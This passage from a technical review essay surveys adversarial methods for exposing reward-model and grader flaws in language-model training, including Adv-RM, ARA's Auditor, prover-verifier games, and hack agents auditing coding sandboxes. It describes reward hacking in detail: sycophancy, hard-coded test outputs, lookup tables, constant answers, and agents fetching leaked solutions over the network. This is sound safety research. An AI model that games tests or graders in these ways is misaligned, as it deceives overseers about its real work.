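This is some evidence for the idea behind the 2018 proposal, that comparisons chosen by an attacker are more useful than ordinary ones. The paper doesn't include the most direct control, a reward model trained on 2,000 additional human comparisons. The closest comparison is with RRM, a method that enlarges the dataset with little effort by pairing each response with responses to unrelated prompts. RRM did well, but training with Adv-RM stayed stable for longer. Language models and a reward model judged all the policies trained on human comparisons, so the two-to-threefold gain is open to the same doubt about the judges as the attack results.

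In the gold-reward setting, about 1,000 adversarial pairs produced the best policy, and adding more made it worse. The researchers suspect that the attacks are too similar, so the reward model overfits to them. Nothing in the attacker's reward encourages varied attacks.

### What it costs to leave people out

Conventional training took 224 hours of computing on NVIDIA A100 chips, with 32 for the reward model and 192 for the policy. Adv-RM took 672 hours, because each of its two rounds also required training another attacker (192 hours) and another reward model (32 hours). The total doesn't include training the second reward model, so a developer who doesn't already have one would need more computing time.

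Leike and colleagues worried that reviewing every failure would take too much human work. Adv-RM replaces about 2,000 human comparisons with 448 chip-hours of computing, or roughly 13 minutes per pair. That is a good trade for most developers, and it doesn't require an annotator who can recognise subtle failures.

Some of the labels used for retraining may be wrong. Annotators did not confirm about a fifth of the attacks on the two NVIDIA models, partly because they could call two responses equally good. At that rate, 1,000 retraining pairs would include about 200 labels that a person would not have given. In the gold-reward setting, the rate was under 1% on training prompts, so the risk varies a lot with the target and the second model.

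Retraining on these errors would also consistently move the target towards the second reward model's mistakes. When the target correctly gives an unusual answer a high score and the second model wrongly gives it a low one, Adv-RM labels the good answer as the bad one. A reward model for Go that learned from human games might have wrongly given AlphaGo's famous move a low score in the same way. A simple precaution would be to have people check a random sample of the pairs. If they found no wrong labels among 100, the error rate would probably be below 3%.

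### Errors that both reward models share

Adv-RM depends on the assumption that a response is bad if the two reward models disagree about it in the right direction. Bukharin and colleagues tested this in the gold-reward setting. Disagreement was almost uncorrelated with the gold reward among ordinary responses (−0.05), but the correlation was −0.70 among the attacker's responses, where disagreement was much larger. Large disagreement is therefore a fairly good sign that a response is bad, while small disagreement is weak evidence either way.

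The converse fails, because two reward models can agree and both be wrong. To see what this does to the attacker, split each score into the true reward $r^*$, an error $c$ that both models share, and an error $u_i$ that belongs to one model alone, so that $r_i = r^* + c + u_i$. For a response above the threshold, the attacker's reward is then

$$r_1 - \lambda r_2 = -(\lambda - 1)(r^* + c) + u_1 - \lambda u_2$$

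The true reward and the shared error appear in the attacker's reward only as a sum. With $\lambda = 10$ and no separate errors, a response with a true reward of −2 that both models overrate by 3 gives the attacker −9, the same as an accurately scored response with a true reward of 1. Training therefore pushes the attacker away from responses that both models overrate, just as it does from good ones.

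*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves that no calculation on the scores alone can reveal an error shared by all the reward models, however many there are. If the true reward of a response increases by any amount $h$ and every model's error decreases by $h$, all the scores stay the same, so nothing computed from them can distinguish the two cases. Detecting the error requires outside information, such as human judgment or a program that checks the answer, or an extra assumption about how the errors behave.

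There is discouraging evidence that reward models share errors. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained 25 reward models for each of three tasks at each of three sizes. They started from five language models that differed only in the random seed used in pretraining, the first stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text, and trained each of them on the task five times. All 25 were about equally accurate on ordinary test data. When they used one of these reward models to pick the best of many answers, the models from the same pretraining also overrated that answer, while those from a different pretraining scored it much lower.

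The two reward models in Adv-RM's gold-reward setting differ only in the order of their training data, which is even less difference than that comparison suggests a developer should want. The attack still succeeded almost every time, so there are evidently many errors specific to one model, but we can't learn anything from this success about the errors the two models share.

Different pretraining is not enough either. Eisenstein and colleagues trained policies on the combined score of five reward models, pretrained separately, and found five kinds of reward hacking that all the models gave high scores to. Policies trained to be helpful gave about half of their answers as lists, compared with 8% in the human data. Summaries doubled in length and copied more from the source, but became short and left out numbers when the reward was for factual accuracy. The researchers think disagreement between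 reward models is a good guide to uncertainty in close calls, but understates it for answers far from the training data. Training can move a policy towards such answers, where all the reward models may extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

Later work points to two sources of shared error: the underlying language model and the preference data. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) reports that the language model can still substantially influence a reward model trained on very large amounts of preference data. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) examined four reward models from the Gemma and Llama families, all trained on the same comparisons. They rewrote answers to be vaguer or to contain more jargon, and asked people which version was better. For both changes, the reward models disagreed with the human majority more than half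 the time on average.

Language models used as judges had similar faults. The three that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested preferred the more flattering version of an answer 75% to 85% of the time, while people preferred it about half the time. A developer who uses such a judge to confirm an attacker's findings may therefore dismiss real failures.

Adding reward models to a group helps less than it would if their errors were independent. Afrin and Shihab estimate that in one set of tests four reward models were equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones. The true figure could be higher, because they measured errors against another learned judge, and any mistake by that judge looks like an error that all four share. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a policy trained for long enough against such a group became more accurate on school mathematics problems and then less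 accurate, while the group's score kept rising. The policy had found patterns of reasoning that most of the evaluators accepted even though the answers were wrong.

One limit that Bukharin and colleagues list for their method is that both reward models can share errors. A developer can reduce these errors by choosing a second reward model with different pretraining and preference data. Of the three attacks, the one on the Skywork model came closest to this, with a target built on Gemma and a second model built on Llama, and it was also the most successful. People have to find the remaining shared errors, and the algebra suggests checking responses that both reward models score high, which are the ones Adv-RM's filter discards.

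### Failures outside ordinary language

Adv-RM's attacker starts as a language model and mostly writes readable text. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) trained an attacker whose output didn't have to be natural language and rewarded it only with the target reward model's score. It learned to write meaningless text that leading reward models scored well above answers written by GPT-5. Random text scored very low, so the attacker must have found particular patterns that these models overrate, rather than benefiting from a tendency to overrate anything unfamiliar.

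The method needs no second reward model because the text is obviously worthless. It therefore avoids the problem of shared errors, but it only looks for failures this obvious.

Such failures matter for training only if a policy would reach them. Zhang and colleagues switched off the KL penalty for their attacker, and that penalty discourages gibberish. Suppose a policy always writes one nonsensical response containing 100 words that the starting model would each have chosen with probability 1 in 1,000. Its divergence is $100 \times \log 1000 \approx 691$, so with $\beta = 0.1$ the penalty is 69 points. If the nonsense scores 30 points more than a good answer, the penalty outweighs the gain. With $\beta = 0.01$ the penalty is only 7 points, so the nonsense still comes out ahead, although the policy would have to come across it first. A developer who trains with a weak penalty or none has reason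 to worry, as does anyone whose reward model scores text from people who want to cheat it. Zhang and colleagues leave training against such text to future work.

The same arithmetic applies to Adv-RM's failures. If a policy omits punctuation in 20 places where the starting model would have omitted it one time in ten, the divergence is 46 and the penalty at $\beta = 0.1$ is under 5 points. Vague or flattering answers incur an even smaller penalty because the starting model often writes them. A policy in training is most likely to drift into these failures, but reward models tend to share them, so an attacker that relies on disagreement between reward models is poorly suited to finding them.

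## Attackers and detectors trained against each other

Adv-RM ran for only two rounds of attack and retraining. Other researchers have built methods around repeating this cycle. The attacker trains on the errors the detector currently misses, and the detector trains on what the attacker currently produces, so the errors are supposed to get harder to detect as training goes on.

Training the attacker and detector against each other adds two ways to fail. The two can keep adapting to each other without either improving, and the detector can learn to recognise the attacker's style instead of its errors. Researchers also still need a way to tell which of the attacker's outputs are failures.

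### Who labels the failures

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen, Leike and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) used grade-school mathematics, which made solutions easy to label. They used models from the GPT-4 family. A large model, the *prover*, wrote worked solutions to word problems. A much smaller model, the *verifier*, learned from pairs of solutions to score correct ones above incorrect ones, using the Bradley-Terry formula. The prompt told the prover whether to be helpful or sneaky. In both roles, the prover earned reward for solutions that the verifier scored high, but they had to be correct in the helpful role and incorrect in the sneaky role.

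Every problem had a known answer, and a program compared it with the prover's final answer. This gave the researchers something close to the true reward, as the game score did in the Atari experiment. However, a solution with faulty steps still counted as correct if its final number was right.

Write $V'$ for the verifier's score minus the average score of the prover's solutions to the same problem in the same role. The reward that worked best was

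$$R = \begin{cases} V' & \text{if } V'>0 \text{ and the solution fits the role}\\ -V' & \text{if } V'>0 \text{ and it does not}\\ -1 & \text{if } V'\le 0\end{cases}$$

A correct solution from the helpful prover that scores 0.8 above average receives a reward of 0.8, and an incorrect one with the same score receives −0.8. A correct solution that scores slightly below average receives −1, so the prover is rewarded for correctness only when its solution is also more convincing than average.

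A *process reward model* judges a solution one step at a time, so it can locate errors that checking only the final answer can't. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025) describes APRM, a method that trains such a model against a generator of wrong steps. Labelling steps by hand is expensive, so the researchers started from the reference solutions in MATH, a public set of mathematics problems, and trained the generator to turn correct steps into wrong ones. The generator got +1 for a wrong step that the reward model accepted, 0 for a wrong step that it caught, and −1 for a step that was still correct. The reward model got +1 for a right verdict and −1 for a wrong one. Both were built on Llama-3.1-8B.

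A program decided whether a rewritten step was wrong by comparing it with the original, checking among other things whether the two formulas simplified to the same expression, gave the same numbers and had consistent units. It also required edits to be small. The new step had to be between half and twice as long as the old one, with a normalised edit distance of at most 0.35, so only about a third of the text could change. This is more like the fixed $\varepsilon$ in image research than a search for the smallest change. The limit may have been loose in practice, since two of the paper's three sample errors reword the whole step.

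Comparing steps with a reference can produce wrong labels. If the reference turns $2x + 4 = 10$ into $2x = 6$ and the generator writes $x + 2 = 5$, the generator's step is right, but the symbolic check counts the different formula as a sign of an error.

Ordinary conversation has neither known answers nor reference steps. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, proposed a method (ARA) for this harder case. They train an attacker, the Hacker, against a frozen reward model, together with a detector, the Auditor. The Auditor is a small network of 25 to 50 million parameters that never sees the text of a response. Its input is $h$, the 4,096 numbers in the reward model's last layer before the score, and its output $A(h)$ is the estimated probability that the response is genuinely good. The researchers expect an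 exploit to activate different features inside the reward model than a good answer does, even when both get the same score. The Hacker $H$ maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,r_\phi(x,y) + \lambda_A \log A(h)\,\big] \;-\; \beta_H\,\mathrm{KL}(H\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

This objective rewards a high score and penalises both responses that the Auditor suspects and drift from the starting model. With the paper's $\lambda_A = 0.5$, a response that the Auditor considers 19% likely to be genuine loses 0.83 points, and one that it considers 82% likely loses 0.10.

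In the first version of the paper, from February 2026, the Auditor learns from examples of genuine responses and exploits. The genuine responses are those that people preferred in the reward model's training data. The exploits are the Hacker's responses, some from the current Hacker and the rest from a replay buffer of up to 1,000 earlier responses that scored high and fooled the Auditor at the time. When the buffer is full, new responses replace those the Auditor now catches easily.

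This procedure never checks that a response is bad. An excellent honest answer has a high score and a high $A$, so it satisfies the Hacker's objective and would go into the buffer as an exploit. Adv-RM reduces this risk with a second reward model, and Kirchner and colleagues avoid most of it by using problems whose answers they know.

A later version of the ARA paper reports a "verified exploit yield" of 0.71 for the Hacker, which suggests that nearly three in ten of its candidates were not real exploits. When the researchers instead rewarded the Hacker with the score multiplied by a power of $A$, the yield fell to 0.44. They explain that this product encourages the Hacker to produce ordinary good answers. The three-term objective does too, though evidently less strongly.

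### Whether the game settles

When a network trains on a fixed loss, a small enough step along the gradient lowers the loss. With two learners, each one's progress changes the other's problem. Suppose that one player chooses $x$ to make the product $xy$ as large as possible, and the other chooses $y$ to make it as small as possible. At $x = y = 0$ neither can gain by moving. If both take gradient steps of size $\eta$, then

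$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \eta\,y_t, \qquad y_{t+1} = y_t - \eta\,x_t$$

and $x^2 + y^2$ grows by a factor of $1 + \eta^2$ at every step. The players circle the equilibrium and drift outwards. With $\eta = 0.1$ they are about 145 times as far away after 1,000 steps.

Juneja and colleagues used a remedy called optimistic gradient descent-ascent. If $z$ stands for the parameters of both players and $-F(z)$ for the direction in which each improves its own payoff, the update is

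$$z_{t+1} = z_t - \eta\,\big(2F(z_t) - F(z_{t-1})\big)$$

The update uses the previous gradient to estimate how the gradient is turning and corrects for it. In the $xy$ game, the players then spiral inwards if the steps are small.

They also state two theorems about their game. One is that it has at least one Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by deviating alone. The other is that the optimistic updates approach the equilibrium at a linear rate, meaning the error shrinks roughly by a constant factor per step.

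The second theorem assumes strong monotonicity, which roughly means that the combined gradient always pulls the two players back towards the equilibrium. The paper infers this from the penalties on drift and the bonuses for randomness, which make each player's payoff concave in its own strategy. That isn't enough when the two payoffs don't cancel. Take

$$u_1 = -\tfrac12x^2 + 2xy, \qquad u_2 = -\tfrac12y^2 + 2xy$$

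Each payoff is concave in its own player's variable, and the only equilibrium is $x = y = 0$. But if both variables start at 0.01, each player gains by increasing its own, and both grow without limit. In a zero-sum game the cross terms would cancel and the inference would hold. The paper stresses that its game is not zero-sum, so it would have to show that the penalties outweigh the cross terms. In a footnote, the researchers say they don't claim to find the equilibrium, since an equilibrium in strategies doesn't imply that training the networks' weights will reach it.

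The equilibrium may not be useful either. Both payoffs, as written, average only over the generator's steps. Ignoring the penalties, suppose the generator always writes errors and the reward model rejects everything. The reward model is then always right, and writing a correct step would lower the generator's payoff from 0 to −1. This is a Nash equilibrium, but the reward model is worthless. Training avoids this outcome because half of the reward model's examples are correct reference steps, so the theorems describe a different game from the one used in training.

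Kirchner and colleagues analysed a version of their game in which the verifier commits to a strategy first and the prover then responds as well as it can, known as a Stackelberg game. Because the verifier commits first, it has to withstand the best attack on it. The researchers proved that if the prover can write any text, an equilibrium exists exactly when the helpful prover finds, for every problem, a correct solution that the verifier accepts, and the verifier rejects every incorrect solution. They acknowledge that the theorem doesn't guarantee that training finds such a verifier.

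Training ran in rounds. The prover and verifier each started every round from their initial weights. The verifier trained on a mixture of solutions from the original model and the provers of all earlier rounds, with equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions. The verifier and prover trained on separate halves of the problems.

Training went well when the verifier's pretraining compute was between a thousandth and about a sixtieth of the prover's. At a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and the solutions degenerated. A verifier as large as the prover didn't become more robust from round to round. The researchers suspect that a prover so similar to the verifier can easily simulate its mistakes, though they can't rule out badly chosen training settings as the cause.

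ARA uses several training rules to keep the two sides in balance. For the first 200 steps, the Auditor gets one update for every five of the Hacker's. After that, the Auditor is updated only while its average $A$ for recent Hacker responses is above 0.5, so its training pauses whenever it is ahead. The Hacker trains against a slow-moving copy of the Auditor. Each update moves the copy's weights 0.5% of the way toward the current Auditor's, so the copy takes about 138 updates to move halfway to a new set of weights. The replay buffer stops the Auditor from forgetting old exploits.

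In the later version of the paper, removing the warm-up raised the rate of cheating on code from 18.4% to 25.5%, and cutting the buffer to 250 responses raised it to 25.0%. So the balance needs some care, but the method didn't collapse under any setting in that comparison.

APRM depended more on its stabilisers, the optimistic updates and the bonus for randomness. Without them, it did worse than a reward model trained with no adversary. Juneja and colleagues used their reward model to guide a separate language model, the solver, through test problems. When APRM was trained without the stabilisers, the solver GPT-OSS-20B scored 83.6% on problems like those in training and 67.2% and 82.8% on two other benchmarks. With a reward model from ReST-MCTS, which labels steps by tree search and has no adversary, it scored 91.0%, 68.3% and 84.7%. With the stabilisers, APRM matched ReST-MCTS on the first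 benchmark and beat it on the other two.

### How well the detectors held up

To test their verifiers, Kirchner and colleagues trained new sneaky provers that had no helpful role, using three different rewards, including one based only on the verifier's score. Over the rounds, these attackers needed more training steps to find an exploit. After the first round, none of them broke a verifier that had a hundredth of the prover's compute within 8,000 steps, but two of the three still broke a verifier a tenth of that size until the fifth round. The researchers note that no simple test covers every possible sneaky prover, so the step counts measure how much training an attack takes rather than whether one exists.

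They also ran the procedure without roles, rewarding the prover only for the verifier's score, so the attacker was an ordinary policy, as in the Atari experiment. Provers generally took longer to over-optimise against the verifiers in later rounds, but the verifiers only sometimes became more resistant to deliberately sneaky provers.

The game was meant to make solutions easier for people to check. In the main study, 75 contractors made about 16,000 judgments, with 45 seconds for each solution. A prover trained only for correct answers became very accurate, but its solutions grew long and eventually almost unreadable. People judged them less accurately and more slowly. The helpful prover's solutions became easier to judge over the rounds. By the end, people judged them about as well as the starting model's solutions, and the helpful prover was correct much more often than the starting model,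 though less often than the prover trained only for correctness.

The sneaky prover's errors became harder to see. One late solution works out how much two flatmates should each pay for paint. They need to cover 1,150 square feet, and each gallon covers 400. The solution gives $1150/400$ as 3.25, rounds up to four gallons and arrives at 100 dollars each. The division gives 2.875, so three gallons are enough and the right answer is 75 dollars each. The rest of the reasoning is sound. When GPT-4 checked the solutions piece by piece, the worst piece stayed bad over the rounds while the average piece improved, so the flaws were becoming more local.

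People also caught fewer of the errors from later rounds, but this result comes from a pilot with ten contractors that the researchers call potentially flawed. The contractors saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue may have affected them. Practice would have helped them in later rounds, so the main alternative explanation is fatigue. If the later errors were in fact harder to catch, the user's review in the 2018 proposal would get harder as the attacker improved.

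APRM's gains are smaller than its paper reports. Juneja and colleagues report an average gain of 3.4 points over ReST-MCTS across four solvers and five mathematics benchmarks, but a plain average of the scores in their results gives 2.3. For the solver Gemma-3-27B, they list ReST-MCTS's average as 72.6, although its five scores average 79.9. They use the lower figure to argue that reward models trained on fixed data get worse as solvers get stronger.

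The gain was largest on OlympiadBench, at about 5 points. On MATH500, which resembles the training problems, APRM matched ReST-MCTS or scored slightly lower for every solver.

The researchers also used the reward models to train policies. Gemma-3-12B reached 86.8% on MATH500 when trained with APRM's step scores, compared with 83.0% with the ReST-MCTS reward model and 80.0% when trained on final answers alone. On JEEBench, a harder set of exam questions, the figures were 58.6%, 51.6% and 48.2%. APRM took 72 hours of GPU time to train and ReST-MCTS took 60.

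ARA uses its detector differently. Instead of retraining the reward model, Beigi and colleagues freeze the Auditor and train a new policy on the *gated reward*

$$r_{\text{gated}}(x,y) = r_\phi(x,y)\cdot A(h)^{\gamma}$$

with $\gamma = 2$ for conversation and summaries and $\gamma = 3$ for code. In one of their tests, the reward model gave genuine responses an average score of 0.91 and exploits 0.89, while the Auditor gave them average probabilities of 0.82 and 0.19. A genuine response with those averages keeps $0.91 \times 0.82^2 = 0.61$ of its reward. The exploit keeps $0.89 \times 0.19^2 = 0.03$. An advantage of 2% has become a factor of 19.

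The multiplication works only if scores are positive. Subtracting 1 from every score shouldn't change the ranking, but the genuine response then gets $-0.09 \times 0.67 = -0.06$ and the exploit gets $-0.11 \times 0.04 = -0.004$, which puts the exploit ahead. The scores in the example lie between 0 and 1, so they avoid this problem, but a developer whose reward model gives negative scores would have to rescale them first.

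The first version of the paper compares methods on Llama-2-7B for three kinds of reward hacking. The first is *sycophancy*, which here means giving up a correct answer when the user disagrees. The second is padding summaries, and the third is cheating on programming tasks with visible tests, for example by writing the expected outputs into the code.

| Training | Sycophancy | Helpfulness | Summary length (tokens) | Cheating on code | Hidden tests passed |
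|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 36.2% | 41.3 | 148 | 4.2% | 28.5% |
| Plain reinforcement learning | 72.4% | 76.8 | 347 | 61.3% | 34.2% |
| With a KL penalty | 58.3% | 68.2 | 268 | 48.5% | 31.8% |
| Averaging several reward models | 52.8% | 64.6 | 224 | 44.3% | 34.0% |
| ARA | 38.4% | 77.2 | 162 | 19.6% | 35.8% |

ARA kept the gains of plain training and removed most of the hacking, but the policy still cheated on code almost five times as often as the starting model, with GPT-4 judging what counted as cheating. The later version of the paper lists the same training settings and reports slightly better results for ARA: 36.4% sycophancy, 157 tokens, 18.4% cheating and 38.4% of hidden tests passed.

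In this second stage, the policy trains against a fixed learned score, as the new Atari agents did. Beigi and colleagues expect the Auditor to remain reliable because the Hacker was trained to evade it and an ordinary policy is not. But the policy's gated reward rises with $A$, and its KL penalty coefficient was 0.05, compared with 0.1 for the Hacker. The policy was therefore freer than the Hacker to move into regions where nobody had tested the Auditor, although its learning rate was half the Hacker's.

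### Recognising errors or recognising the attacker

If nearly all of a detector's correct examples come from one writer and its incorrect examples from another, it can do well in training by telling the writers apart. Kirchner and colleagues had this problem from the second round on. The verifier's data then contained mostly correct solutions from the helpful prover and mostly incorrect ones from the sneaky prover, so any difference in style between the two provers predicted correctness.

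They measured the problem by training a very small network to guess which prover had written a solution. It guessed almost perfectly for the first round's provers but little better than chance for the last round's, so by then the verifier could no longer rely on obvious differences in style.

This depended on the reward. An alternative reward gave the verifier's score to solutions that fitted the prover's role and a fixed −2 to all others. Under it, the two provers stayed easy to tell apart throughout, and the verifier didn't become steadily harder to fool. The researchers attribute this to each prover quickly settling into its own style. The reward that prioritized being convincing kept their styles closer together, because both provers had to write the kind of solution the verifier already scored highly.

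In ARA's first version, the genuine responses come from the preference data and the exploits come from the Hacker, so an Auditor that learned only to recognise text from the preference data would do well in training. It would also do well in the test with 500 responses of each kind, because the genuine ones there came from the preference data too. A policy rewarded for resembling that data might well become less sycophantic and less wordy, as ARA's policies did. The rise in hidden tests passed is harder to explain this way.

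The transfer results help separate the two explanations. Beigi and colleagues trained the Auditor on one kind of hacking and tested it on the others. Each number below is the probability that the Auditor ranks a random genuine response above a random exploit, so guessing would give 0.5.

| Auditor trained on | Sycophancy | Length | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.58 |
| Length | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.55 |
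| Code | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.84 |

Detection transfers between sycophancy and length exploits, which also look similar inside the reward model, but barely transfers between either of them and code exploits. The Auditor seems to have learned to recognize a group of related exploits rather than exploitation in general. Hacking transferred more widely than detection did. A Hacker trained only on code became sycophantic in 58.7% of cases, up from 36.2%.

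The paper counts some of the reduced hacking in other domains as transfer too. An Auditor trained on sycophancy cut cheating on code from 61.3% to 48.2%. But a plain KL penalty cut it to 48.5%, and an Auditor with no information acts much like a stronger KL penalty. If it gave every response the same probability $a$, the policy would maximise

$$a^{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}[r_\phi] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL} \;=\; a^{\gamma}\Big(\mathbb{E}[r_\phi] - \frac{\beta}{a^{\gamma}}\,\mathrm{KL}\Big)$$

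With $a = 0.5$ and $\gamma = 2$, this is ordinary training with four times the penalty, so the reduction in cheating is weak evidence that the sycophancy Auditor detected anything about code. Its effect on length is too large to be explained by the larger penalty. It brought summaries down to 178 tokens, compared with 268 with the KL penalty.

APRM's generator edits reference steps, so its wrong steps start out in much the same style as the correct ones. This makes it harder for the reward model to judge a step by who wrote it. The errors still all come from one generator, however. Juneja and colleagues show how these errors changed during training, using a problem about a die whose faces change after the first roll. Early on, the generator miscounted the odd faces. Later it correctly found probabilities of 1/3 and 1/6 for the two cases, but then took their plain average, 1/4. Weighting each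 case by its likelihood gives the correct answer, 2/9.

The reward model learned to catch calculation and unit errors, including a missing conversion from centimetres to metres in a chemistry problem unlike anything in its training. But it repeatedly missed theorems applied where their conditions don't hold. In one case it accepted a solver's use of the alternating series test on a series whose signs don't alternate. The researchers suspect that their 8-billion-parameter generator struggled to produce such errors. When they tried 13-billion-parameter models, enlarging the generator improved the solvers' accuracy more than enlarging the reward model did.

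## Agents that test training environments for exploits

When a company trains an agent to write software, the reward often comes from a *grader* instead of a learned reward model. The agent gets a task and a copy of the code in a *sandbox*, an isolated computer where it can run commands, and it earns the reward if its changes pass a set of tests. Other graders compare files with a reference answer or use a language model to check the work against a list of criteria. A grader can overrate bad work just as a reward model can, because tests check only part of what the user wants. The 2018 search for flaws therefore applies here with little change. The attacker looks for work that the grader accepts but the user would reject.

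The sandbox gives an attacker more to try, since it may contain a leftover copy of the solution, the hidden tests, or a network connection to a site where somebody has published the answer. These weaknesses show up only when the attacker acts inside the environment, as with the reward tampering that Leike and colleagues described.

### Xiaomi's hack agent

*MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi, describes such a search during the development of two language models. About two thirds of the models' reinforcement-learning tasks were coding tasks. In early experiments, the models sometimes passed the tests by looking beyond the material provided for the task and finding the bug's published fix, so earning the reward didn't show that they could repair the bug themselves.

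The Xiaomi team first cleaned the environments. They deleted build leftovers, caches and later versions of the code that could reveal a solution, and they restricted network access. Then they had a "hack agent" search the cleaned environments for exploits. They gave it examples from the early experiments, and it checked for those while looking for new ones. The agent found many exploits that the team had not seen in training and that their cleaning had missed. The team blocked these exploits and ran the agent again, and they repeated this until it could no longer find a working exploit in any environment.

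The report plots the share of environments found hackable in each round, but its text doesn't give the number of environments, rounds or exploits. It says confirmed hacks stayed below 2% of attempts throughout both models' training. Each training step used about 25,000 attempts, so if the figure covers all of them, 2% would be about 500 confirmed hacks per step. The figure excludes any hacks the auditors missed.

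We can't tell how much of this low rate is due to the hack agent, because the report doesn't include a training run without it. *Maco-RL* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) provides a rough comparison, with a different model and different tasks. In an early run, before removing the leaks, they found hacks in 12% of all attempts and 43% of rewarded attempts on one kind of coding task.

A final round in which the hack agent finds no exploits is also weaker evidence than it sounds. If ten environments each still have a subtle exploit that the agent finds 5% of the time, the chance that it misses all ten in one round is $0.95^{10}$, or about 60%.

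Xiaomi therefore kept looking for hacks during training. On many of the coding tasks, a language model compared the 16 attempts at a task, and if it confirmed that one had used a leaked or outside answer, it set that attempt's reward to zero. Some arithmetic shows how good this check has to be. Training reinforces an attempt according to its *advantage*, which is its reward minus the group's average. Suppose that 4 of the 16 attempts pass and one of the 4 is a hack. If the check misses the hack, its advantage is $1 - 4/16 = 0.75$, the same as for an honest solution. If the check catches it, the average falls to 3/16 and the hack's advantage is about −0.19. With $c$ for the share of such hacks that the check catches, the two effects cancel when

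$$(1-c)\cdot 0.75 \;-\; c\cdot 0.1875 = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad c = 0.8$$

Without Xiaomi's further adjustments for solution quality, training would make this hack more common on average unless the check caught more than 80% of cases. If the hack is the only attempt that passes, catching it leaves all 16 attempts with a reward and an advantage of zero, so training neither reinforces nor discourages the hack.

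The team also took cases of hacking from the early experiments, had the model explain what was wrong with its reasoning and continue properly, and trained on the corrected versions. The 2018 proposal used failures in a similar way, but to correct the reward model rather than the policy. The report says the corrected examples improved the model's behaviour, but gives no figures.

*IQuest-Q1* (2026) describes similar cleaning, restrictions on the agent while it works, and audits of its attempts, but it doesn't describe an agent that searches for exploits beforehand.

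### Exploits that appear during training

In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) at the company General Reasoning trained a language model to act as a team of up to nine agents in 147 environments. They checked the environments beforehand, but relied mainly on the model in training to expose flaws. Every one to three days they searched the records of 10,000 to 100,000 sessions for signs of exploits, and they confirmed each finding in the raw logs before acting on it. Over the run they merged 305 fixes across 114 environment repositories, though some of these repaired broken tasks, such as problems with no description, rather than exploits.

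The exploits they describe fall into five classes:

| Class | Example or extent |
|---|---|
| Leaked reference answers | 60 environments revealed some form of the answer, mostly in feedback or error messages |
| Solutions left in the environment | Hidden tests or the finished code remained where the agent could read them |
| Delegation | A program that the agents had to write from scratch passed the work to an existing one |
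| Lookup tables | A table of expected outputs scored 1,247, and the best honest program scored 289 |
| Constant answers | A graphics driver that mostly reported failure scored over 0.7, and the best honest one 0.37 |

The model trained for reward, as the Atari agents did, and exploits were one way to get it. Nobody told it to look for flaws, but Zarov and colleagues call the policy the most thorough auditor because many of these classes were first found in its sessions rather than in code review. The number of attempts helps explain this. A shortcut that a model takes once in 10,000 attempts would probably not appear in a few trial runs, but it would appear two or three times in each of Xiaomi's training steps. If it earned a reward, training would then make it more common.

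The disadvantage is that the policy has already learned from an exploit by the time anyone finds it. When the researchers blocked one exploit, the model also tended to find another. After they removed solutions from the code history of one set of tasks, a later audit found that the model had fetched the answer over the network in 24 of 66 sessions. Those sessions scored 0.58 on average, and the others 0.05. The researchers concluded that a fix should guarantee the property they care about, such as the model writing a program from scratch, instead of blocking the latest exploit.

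Some flaws could be found without reading the agents' work. If many sessions end with exactly the same score, the agents probably earned it with a constant answer. In one environment, 53 of 225 sessions ended with the same score, which was 75% of the best honest result.

The formula for combining results can create this kind of flaw. One environment asked the agents' program to tell valid inputs from invalid ones and multiplied its success rates on the two kinds. A program that always answers "valid" gets $1 \times 0 = 0$, as it should, but one that flips a coin gets $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$. The researchers calculated that a coin-flipping program would have scored about eight times as much as a partial but genuine solution. For tasks of this kind they recommend Youden's $J$,

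$$J = (\text{success rate on valid inputs}) + (\text{success rate on invalid inputs}) - 1$$

which gives zero for both the constant answer and the coin flip. More generally, they recommend checking before training that empty, constant and do-nothing answers score about zero. That is a very cheap attacker, and it would have caught several of their worst cases.

Their audit also covered coding tasks that Xiaomi had released publicly. In 519 of 2,698 tasks, about a fifth, the finished implementation was still in the code history, although Xiaomi's report describes removing such material from every task. Neither report says whether the hack agent had screened the released versions. If it had, it missed an obvious kind of leak in hundreds of tasks; otherwise, people who train on the public tasks don't benefit from the search that Xiaomi describes.

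### Checking the exploits and the repairs

The exploits an attacker reports may actually be correct solutions. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, checked for this on 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a public collection of real software bugs. Rajan instructed language models to write changes that pass the tests without fixing the bug, then ran the promising ones. Rajan compared the changes that passed with the developers' fix, using inputs chosen by another model. A task counted as hackable if its tests accepted a change that behaved differently from the developers' fix.

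Claude Sonnet 4, as the attacker, found exploits in 11 of the 49 tasks (22%). The newer Claude Sonnet 5.5, with the same instructions, found them in 28, 29 and 28 tasks in three runs, or 58% on average. The measured share of hackable tasks therefore depends on the attacker as well as the tests, and a developer who quotes such a figure should name the attacker. The three runs together exposed 35 tasks, so a single run missed about a fifth of these, and all three may have missed others.

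A bug can have several good fixes, so a difference isn't always a mistake. Counting only differences on inputs that the bug report mentions lowers the rates to 8% for the older attacker and 22% for the newer one.

Both attackers could see part of the real fix and were told not to copy it. Without this excerpt, the newer attacker often solved the task by accident, and 28 of the 91 changes that passed the tests were the real fix. A search that counted every pass as an exploit would have reported these 28 as flaws in the tests, and a developer who changed the tests to block them would have made the tests reject correct work.

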